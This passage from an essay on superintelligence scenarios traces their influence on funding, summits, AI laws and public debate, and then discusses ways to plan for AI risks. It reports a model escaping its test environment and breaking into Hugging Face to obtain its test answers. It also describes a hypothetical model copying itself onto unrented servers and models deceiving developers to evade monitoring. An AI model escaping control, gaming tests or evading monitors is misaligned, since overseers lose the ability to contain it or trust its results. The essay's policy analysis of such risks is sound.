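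But uncertainty might weaken the effect. A player who chose B knew exactly how much the next group would gain, whereas the board's spending would be wasted if the machine never failed. People who want to save the money could use that uncertainty as an excuse. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving option A only a 20% or 0.12% chance of harming later groups. Those are the probabilities that the concerned experts and the sceptics, respectively, gave for an AI catastrophe.

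The other difference is that the game always has a next group. A representative can speak for patients who have lost control of their hospitals, because those patients would exist and could object. If everyone dies, there is nobody in 2060 to represent, and the representative has to argue that people who might never be born are worth bringing into existence. Most of Schubert and colleagues' participants gave the loss of those future people less weight than the deaths, unless they had read about the future that humanity would miss.

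## What have superintelligence scenarios changed in law, institutions and public debate?

Claims that superintelligence scenarios changed laws, public bodies or public debate have to rest on historical evidence, and it is easy to credit the scenarios with more influence than that evidence supports. Psychologists can compare people who have read a scenario with people who haven't, but nobody can observe what governments would have done in 2023 without the extinction statement.

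Four tests help show whether a scenario caused a change. The scenario must have come before the change. The people who decided on the change must have cited the scenario, preferably at the time. The change must have been unlikely without it, and must have lasted after news coverage moved on. A scenario can pass the second test without having caused the change, because a minister can cite it to justify something the ministry already wanted. The third test is the hardest to pass, and the best evidence for it is a record of what decision-makers had planned before they encountered the scenario, or another government that saw the same events and acted differently. The same tests apply to critics' claims that scenarios caused harm, such as a race between states.

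### Asteroids, an earlier case

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), an asteroid destroys Padua and Verona in 2077, and governments set up Project Spaceguard to prevent another impact. In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In March 1989, an asteroid several hundred metres wide passed within twice the Moon's distance from Earth, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards.

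Congress then asked NASA to study how to find such objects. The astronomer David Morrison edited the resulting 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, which took its name from Clarke. It proposed six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but nobody funded them. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same week a House committee voted to ask NASA for a plan. By 1998 NASA had promised to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, which it achieved about three years late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and cut the time the asteroid took to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

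The novel clearly came first, the report cited it in its title, and the programme has lasted for decades. The case may not pass the third test, because the dinosaur evidence and the near miss are enough to explain why Congress asked for a study, and the study had little effect until the comet struck. Later funding also followed events. NASA's inspector general reported that the asteroid budget rose from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014. Between those years, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The programme seems to have taken its name and design from Clarke's scenario but won political support because of visible events.

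It is harder for AI scenarios to have the same effect as asteroid scenarios. Astronomers can count asteroids, so NASA could promise to find 90% and Congress could check. The risks of AI can't be counted this way, and companies make money by building more powerful systems.

### Money after Bostrom's book

In August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Elon Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which distributed about $7 million among 37 research projects that summer. This was a large sum for AI safety research, which hardly anyone had funded before.

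The scenario came before the donation, and Musk cited it. It's also hard to see what else would have moved him to give the money then, since no incident had frightened anyone and the AI systems of 2014 could recognise cats and play old video games but could not hold a conversation. The book was not the only cause, because the founders had started the institute some months before publication, but earlier writing of the same kind had worried several of them. Other donors later joined in, and in 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million to start a centre for such research at Berkeley. Of the benefits that defenders claim for superintelligence scenarios, this funding has the best evidence, though the amounts were tiny by the standards of the AI industry.

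### The Bletchley summit, the institutes and two laws

Britain is a useful case because its government published its plans for AI shortly before the warnings of 2023. In a white paper that March, it proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and gave little space to catastrophic risk. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The extinction statement appeared six days later, and just over a week after that Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech before the summit he quoted the statement and said that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, there was a risk of losing control of a superintelligence. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in which they acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

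ChatGPT's release can't explain why governments reacted so differently, since it reached many countries in the same months. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked it for about four weeks over privacy. The superintelligence scenarios and AI companies' access to Sunak probably both contributed to the difference. Sunak also had ordinary political reasons to act, since a summit on safety gave Britain a role between the United States and the EU.

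The institutions have survived, but their original purpose has weakened. Britain's institute changed its name but still tests frontier models, including for the cheating described earlier. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI and told officials to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had adopted under it (Federal Register, 2025). At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States did not sign a document that more than 60 countries signed (Fortune, 2025), and Vice President JD Vance warned that overregulation would deter innovators. The summits' names also changed, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026.

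Legislators have also written parts of the scenarios into law. A recital in the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists models copying themselves or training other models as a risk, though recitals only explain the law and impose no duties. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them while ChatGPT was spreading, so it is difficult to separate the scenarios' influence from ChatGPT's.

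California provides clearer evidence. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. The law revised the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of that bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organization that published the extinction statement. The bill would probably not have been introduced without people who took the scenarios seriously.

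### AI 2027 and its readers

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. They wrote the scenario period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. After finishing one ending, in which the AI race continues and ends in disaster, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

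Millions of people have read the paper, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vance was one of them. In a May 2025 interview, Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat, who had just spoken to Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

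Some readers saw Vance's answer as a triumph because a sitting vice president had treated a pause as conceivable, after a decade in which Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China. Others thought he had taken the wrong lesson from a thriller whose plot depends on a race with a Chinese company. It is hard to find a decision that followed from the answer, and two months after the interview the administration published its AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. AI 2027 passes the first two tests, but in its first year there was no policy change to which the other two could be applied.

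AI 2027 has been more accurate than critics expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events described were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
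| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top American companies |

The scenario was published in April 2025 and placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 65% gives about 32 to 51 months, which moves the step to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the dates later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

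The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would give an average of 75%, but the group considers computing power less central, so it averaged by category, which lowered its grade. However, it admits that at least one passage was easy to get right because it described what was already true in April 2025.

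Staff at FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, studied the models before publication and concluded that progress would be slower. A year later, they found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. The authors had meanwhile moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026.

Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted as though he had been deceived when a co-author first announced later dates. Marcus thought the work should have been read as fiction all along. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been only the single most likely year. A forecaster can hold that view and still think the event will probably come later, for example by giving 2027 a 20% chance, no other year more than 10%, and all the years after 2027 a total of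 70%.

Krishnan's annoyance is understandable. Although AI 2027 is a scenario, it states that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and has a year in its title, so it can be late in a way that an undated scenario can't. The dated claim gained it readers in government, but also made its credibility with them depend on its timing. The date looked plausible again in November 2026, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

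### The proposals and disputes of 2026

On July 9, 2026, the same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China make a deal that both can verify, companies publish all AI research, dozens of firms catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Each side could apparently destroy the other's computing capacity if the other cheated. Nineteen days later, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere at once.

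The evidence suggests that recent events in AI, rather than the scenario, inspired the letter, although the dates would allow either. According to *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, an accident one week earlier prompted the letter. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and used an unknown software flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to its test. Another model, from Anthropic, had found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also credited the summer's leaps in capability. Some signatories gave similar reasons. Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws, and Stephanie Chan said the speed of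 progress had surprised her for ten years.

Yet the signatories' main fear in the letter is Good's intelligence explosion, not break-ins. Someone who knew only about the Hugging Face incident might have asked for better security. The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, apparently because they already had a theory of where such incidents could lead. As with the asteroids, the scenario influenced what people asked for once events had led them to act.

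Washington responded by adopting the vocabulary. On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents, and *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. Philosophers had used the word for a machine beyond human abilities, but it could now refer to ordinary software such as a tax office's spam filter. Technology executives signed their voluntary standards at the same meeting, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). A few days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure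 that America "continues to lead the World", according to *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026). The letter had instead called for an international effort to slow down.

The government did restrict AI companies in 2026, but in response to their models' capabilities rather than to scenarios. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The administration's June order on AI, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, cited the national security questions raised by advanced capabilities as grounds for new measures. In November, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column about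 cyberattacks that is unrelated to the scenario of that name, described the White House as scrambling over near-daily reports of possible breaches. The White House had paid little attention to that danger until the previous month.

Scenarios deserve some credit for people noticing these capabilities. Many of the people who built the first tests for dangerous abilities did so because they feared losing control of AI, and Britain's institute exists partly for the same reason. A test that leads an official to restrict a model might not exist without people who had read Bostrom, even if the official never has.

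Dario Amodei's proposals come closest to turning the scenario into rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), the head of Anthropic asked for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposed a general pause but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This would interrupt Good's loop directly. If each generation of models takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine months, slowing progress by a third. If automation cut development to one month, the same wait would make each generation take four months, so progress would be only a quarter as fast. The rule would therefore slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than in normal times, but only in the countries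 and companies that obeyed it.

None of this had become law by early December. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, a charge Timnit Gebru had made against the industry from the other side of the debate. Amodei's request for limits on his own company went further than signing a statement, but it was not yet a change in conduct.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek the agreement, which would cover human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. The proposal passes the second test, since self-improvement is the central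 event of the scenarios, but it is far too early to apply the fourth. The Bletchley declaration suggests what could go wrong, because countries find it easy to agree on principles. Burnham indicated that these should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Vance called what he had read of it "very profound" (NBC News, quoted in Political Wire, 2026). Superintelligence scenarios were probably not the main source of the encyclical, and the church would very likely have spoken about AI and human dignity even if Bostrom had never written his book. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo explained that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote an encyclical about workers in the first industrial revolution, and said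 that AI was bringing another. A Vatican note from January 2025 had mentioned "existential risk", but in connection with autonomous weapons.

The first section asked imaginary voters whether to hand decisions to a machine. In November that question became news. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, publicly favoured keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

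That distinction is useful but difficult to apply. In a health service, for example, the same program could schedule operations, which is a task, and decide which patients should have to wait, which is closer to government. But the exchange was a poor example of deliberation, since it took place mostly among people who run AI companies and consisted largely of statements of position. In September, Landemore (2026) had proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly independent of laboratories and governments should decide such matters.

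Public campaigns have involved a wider range of people. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) won support from teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups, progressive Democrats and a conservative institute for family studies. The text on the campaign site *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, and also raises concerns about jobs, childhood, faith and privacy. The coalition may have needed this mix of issues. An actor who signs because studios want to copy her voice also endorses the demand about superintelligence, so the signatures don't show how many people the scenario itself persuaded.

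### Companies, races and inevitability

The most damaging charge against superintelligence scenarios is that they helped create the companies now trying to build superintelligence. This charge passes the tests better than most claims in the scenarios' favour.

Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. In early 2015 Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had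 spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, partly by getting people like Altman interested in it.

Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the e-mail to Musk was private and dates from the time of the decision. The scenarios came first, the founders cited them, and the companies have lasted. Somebody else would probably have built similar systems anyway, because Google already employed many of the best researchers, and its staff published the design behind modern language models in 2017. But the third test is only whether these particular companies would have existed without the scenarios, and OpenAI probably would not have existed in the same form. Anthropic owes its existence to the scenarios in two ways, because they helped bring about OpenAI and because many of the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021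 did so over concerns about safety.

It is still unclear whether the effect was bad. If powerful AI was coming anyway, it may be better that some of its builders fear it, as the founders would say. Nobody can check this, because we can't compare our world with one in which only Google built such systems. But the $10 million for safety research in 2015 looks very small beside how much the same fears helped the industry.

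The charge that these scenarios fuel a race between states is weaker. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, includes the claim that AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, "hyperstition" the race, meaning that telling the story helps make it true. Some evidence supports this. Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would and should take charge of building superintelligence before China did. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop general AI. When Douthat asked Vance about losing control of AI, Vance answered by talking about China.

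The race fails the first test, though. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared and two and a half years before AI 2027. The scenarios can at most have made an existing rivalry worse, by raising the prize from a better economy to control of the future. A government that expects the winner to take everything will accept more danger to win. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration dismiss any slowdown as a strategic threat. This can happen even when officials are aware of the danger. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of officials put the chance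 of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department.

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped their story would not come true. But authors can't control which part of a story readers remember, and a race is more dramatic than an inspection. *AI 2040*, with its verified deal, looks like an attempt to give the same readers a different story.

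The charge of inevitability is the oldest of the three. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood and feared the threat. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, so a country that banned such advances would only ensure that another got them first. Altman used the same reasoning in his e-mail to Musk.

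Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. This reasoning holds for a single company that can't influence the rest, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Enforceable agreements can change what each party gains by continuing, as arms control treaties sometimes have. A belief in inevitability can still be self-fulfilling if the people building superintelligence hold it. They see no point in holding back, and by continuing they give their rivals another reason to continue.

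By 2026 the same scenarios were having the opposite effect on some of the same people. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's chief scientist and several founders of Anthropic. They accept Vinge's description of the pressure on each company and ask governments to remove that pressure. Their letter is evidence that these scenarios do not always leave people resigned. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios lead to restraint, because everyone who signed could keep working at full speed until an agreement was reached.

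### Laws for future generations

If superintelligence scenarios were an important cause of care for the long-run future, they would probably have helped motivate the laws that protect future generations. The best-known of these laws, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, requires public bodies to consider long-term needs alongside immediate ones and created a commissioner to advise them and review their decisions.

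AI had nothing to do with Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act. The people behind it were thinking of climate change, poverty, health and the Welsh language. After a public consultation called The Wales We Want, ministers introduced the bill in July 2014, the month Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. The Act grew out of a duty to promote sustainable development, which was already in the 1998 law that set up the Welsh Assembly.

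The Act has probably affected conduct, though not reliably. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, after the commissioner objected. The first minister cited both cost and the environment, so the decision can be only partly credited to the Act. Campaigners have had less success in court. When parents used the Act to challenge a school closure, a judge described its central duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

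The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which world leaders adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, has a slightly closer connection with existential risk. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it in a 2021 report that also called for better ways of identifying catastrophic and existential risks. Groups that study such risks, including the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, took part in discussions of the text. But the declaration deals with poverty, peace, debt, the climate and equality, and doesn't mention superintelligence. On new technologies, it calls on governments to share the benefits and reduce the risks. It is not binding, and governments will first review it at the UN session that begins in 2028.

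Neither text passes even the first two tests for AI scenarios, and the Welsh one would certainly exist without them. Both grew out of decades of work on sustainable development, whose supporters could point to rising temperatures and polluted rivers. That origin may have made the Welsh Act more durable than the bodies founded after Bletchley. The Act names no particular catastrophe, so a failed forecast can't discredit it, and a new government can't dismiss the danger as exaggerated without arguing that the future doesn't matter. But the Act also doesn't help anyone recognise an unfamiliar danger.

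The two approaches could work together. The Act covers Welsh health boards. If a board considered putting the machine from the earlier example in charge of its hospitals, the Act would require it to consider patients decades from now, but not whether anyone would still be able to switch the machine off. The commissioner could raise that question and publish an objection, but the board could go ahead anyway.

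## How can societies use such scenarios without neglecting present harms?

A Welsh health board has to think about both this year's patients and those of 2060, because the same budget and managers serve both. AI researchers rarely consider present and future harms together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms such as bias, and AI safety, which mostly studies how powerful systems could fail or escape control. A language model scored nearly all of the papers on how far they engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas. By its scores, 95.4% did little of either, 72 papers combined ideas without engaging with the other side's arguments, 59 did both, and only 32 just attacked the other side.

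The small counts are rough. The researchers' scores at first matched the model's at only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Many of the 95.4% also had no reason to mention the other field. Still, the two fields seem to work separately much more often than they conflict.

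The limited hostility between AI ethics and AI safety comes mainly from AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each field telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström sympathizes with AI safety, but the later count shows a similar imbalance, with 1.48% of ethics papers attacking the other field, compared with 0.34% of safety papers.

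### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and hoped that their shared interest in AI would bring them together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave the camps a more practical reason to read each other's work. Policies, research directions and working relationships established now could greatly affect what happens later, and people who study current systems can use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, if a hospital signs a contract that lets only the supplier inspect its triage software, other hospitals may copy the contract when they buy far more powerful systems. This gives futurists a good reason to care about present harms that set precedents, but a patient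 whom the software wrongly sends home needs help even if the case sets none.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies four questions behind the labels "near-term" and "long-term": how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. One answer doesn't determine the others. Software that already exists could entrench inequality for generations, and people may overlook this if they assume that only future machines have distant effects.

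The labels also lead people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom's real disagreement was about whether work on the danger was important and could achieve anything yet.

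Häggström thinks people should stop using "long-term" for superintelligence. In 2020 the most ambitious analysis put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. By late 2026, some experts thought superintelligence could arrive in 2027, possibly before a bill then in parliament took effect. "Near-term" is an equally poor name for bias, which could last for decades. A minister who accepts this can't leave superintelligence to a successor just because people call it long-term. But forecasts may shift later again, as those behind AI 2027 did for a while, so the case for taking both superintelligence and bias seriously should not depend on them.

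Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the camps are discussing separate dangers. In the decisive type, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the accumulative type, smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

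Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals enter homes through networked refrigerators, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, increased surveillance provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance.

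If Kasirzadeh is right, work on deepfakes or job loss can also reduce existential risk. But the paper doesn't say where the critical thresholds are, so it is hard to test whether a society is approaching one, and almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms don't affect existential risk. People who campaign against those harms would gain little from an argument that values their work only for preventing catastrophe.

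The camps may not need to settle this before they cooperate. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about reasons agree on what to do because the problem is urgent and the disagreement won't end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements on AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that secretly steers people's behaviour. Both camps could support the same law on the last of these, one because it fears companies that profit from surveillance and the other because it fears that one generation could impose its values on all later ones.

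Such agreements can break down unexpectedly because nobody has worked out their limits. They can also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is agreement only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, because it neither resolves the parties' differences nor changes anything. The Bletchley declaration came close to this. A certification scheme with named tests would be more specific, because a company could pass or fail them.

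Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that people focused on either kind of risk use ordinary risk management. They would chart each risk by likelihood and impact, respond in proportion, and check that the responses fit together. Managers can reduce a risk, tolerate it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company already takes this approach when it prepares both for a spill and for the end of its carbon-intensive business.

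The chart can't settle the main dispute. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place human extinction under low likelihood, but the concerned experts' estimate of 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% seem too far apart to belong in one category. Their more useful suggestion is to separate the size of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Estimating the probability of a runaway machine doesn't show who gains influence when ministers spend an afternoon discussing it. Sætra and Danaher doubt that Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru would agree to draw up a chart with people whose motives they distrust, but think the two sides might still cooperate on a few laws.

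### Shared and competing measures

An article in Lawfare argues that present and future risks mostly strengthen the case for the same rules, with oversight at every stage from design to the changes developers make after release. Some measures do help with both kinds of risk, but others help with only one, and a few reduce one while increasing the other.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on the risk from superintelligence | Relation |
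|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people | Gives early warning of systems that evade control | Shared, if "incident" covers both |
| Outside testing | Finds errors and bias | Finds dangerous abilities | Shared, though testers need different skills |
| Compensation for people whom software wrongly denies benefits | Large | Almost none | Competes for money |
| A wait before a model helps to build its successor | Almost none | Possibly large, if rivals also wait | Competes for skilled staff |
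| Publishing a model so that anyone can run it | Lets outsiders study it and reduces dependence on large companies | Makes it impossible to recall | Opposed |

The details of a reporting rule can decide whether it covers present harms as well as the dangers in superintelligence scenarios. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. They don't include the arrest of an innocent person because of a faulty face match. The EU's AI Act defines incidents more broadly for the systems it classes as high-risk, and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

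California could adopt a similar definition and use the same office for both kinds of report. The office would then need staff to sort the reports, or a warning about a model that evades its monitors could get lost among thousands of complaints about chatbots. The office would also need the means to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that reporting laws presume a recipient who can trace an incident to its cause, contain it and repair the damage.

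Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models forces more of a choice between addressing future harms and present ones. The public would keep using existing models during the wait, so it wouldn't help the people those models harm. Suppose three companies each produce two models a year that require a wait, and a government assigns 30 evaluators to each model for 90 days. The six reviews would take about 45 staff-years. If auditing one welfare agency's software takes three staff-years, the government gives up 15 audits a year.

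It could charge the companies for the reviews, but the money wouldn't quickly produce more experienced evaluators. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would probably give up the audits, while someone who puts it at 0.12% might not. Under the expected-value rule, both should keep the audits if the wait would only move the research to a country that doesn't require one, because the wait would then remove almost none of the risk.

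### One scenario, three methods

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose a company discovers on a Friday evening that its newest model is running on servers the company never rented. Three recent methods would help a government use this scenario in different ways.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, whatever their exact probability. They also advise naming observable events that should make everyone reassess, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. For the copied-model scenario, an obvious event to name would be a model escaping from a test environment, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026.

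Sarma and colleagues also explain why officials tend to ignore forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. A more useful question is how much less likely the copying becomes if cloud companies have to verify their customers' identities. Triggers have weaknesses too. People can dispute whether one has occurred, and if the dangerous copy comes a week after the first escape, there is little time to prepare.

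In Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, the same story goes to people who estimate losses for a living. The model for this is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and even gives the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency do the following:

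1. Write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Send it to underwriters, who estimate its probability and cost.
3. Have the underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of the overall risk.
5. Publish the story and the new estimate.
6. Write another story and repeat.

Each round introduces planners to some disasters they hadn't imagined, so that they don't assume the worst past event is the worst possible one. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematics, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of incidents per year multiplied by the average loss per incident. Suppose the underwriters expect a model to copy itself once in 20 years. In 99% of cases the company stops it at a cost of $100 million, and in 1% the model disables hospitals and power grids at a cost of $400 billion. The average loss is then about $4.1 billion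 and the expected yearly loss about $205 million, nearly 98% of which comes from the rare case. The agency's next story should therefore be about how an incident that usually costs $100 million could end up costing $400 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues favour stories that identify the action that would have prevented the disaster, because these show planners where a safeguard belongs. They also want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, and expect the method to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. It could instead increase pessimism if vivid details made the underwriters overestimate a disaster's probability, as in the conjunction fallacy. The method handles extinction badly, because its mathematics requires a finite average loss and people disagree enormously about how to value the loss of all future generations.

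Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do if the copying happened today, including who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut down the servers. These questions can be answered even if nobody knows how likely the event is. The method applies them to a library of scenarios, because planners who rely on a few tend to prepare for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed.

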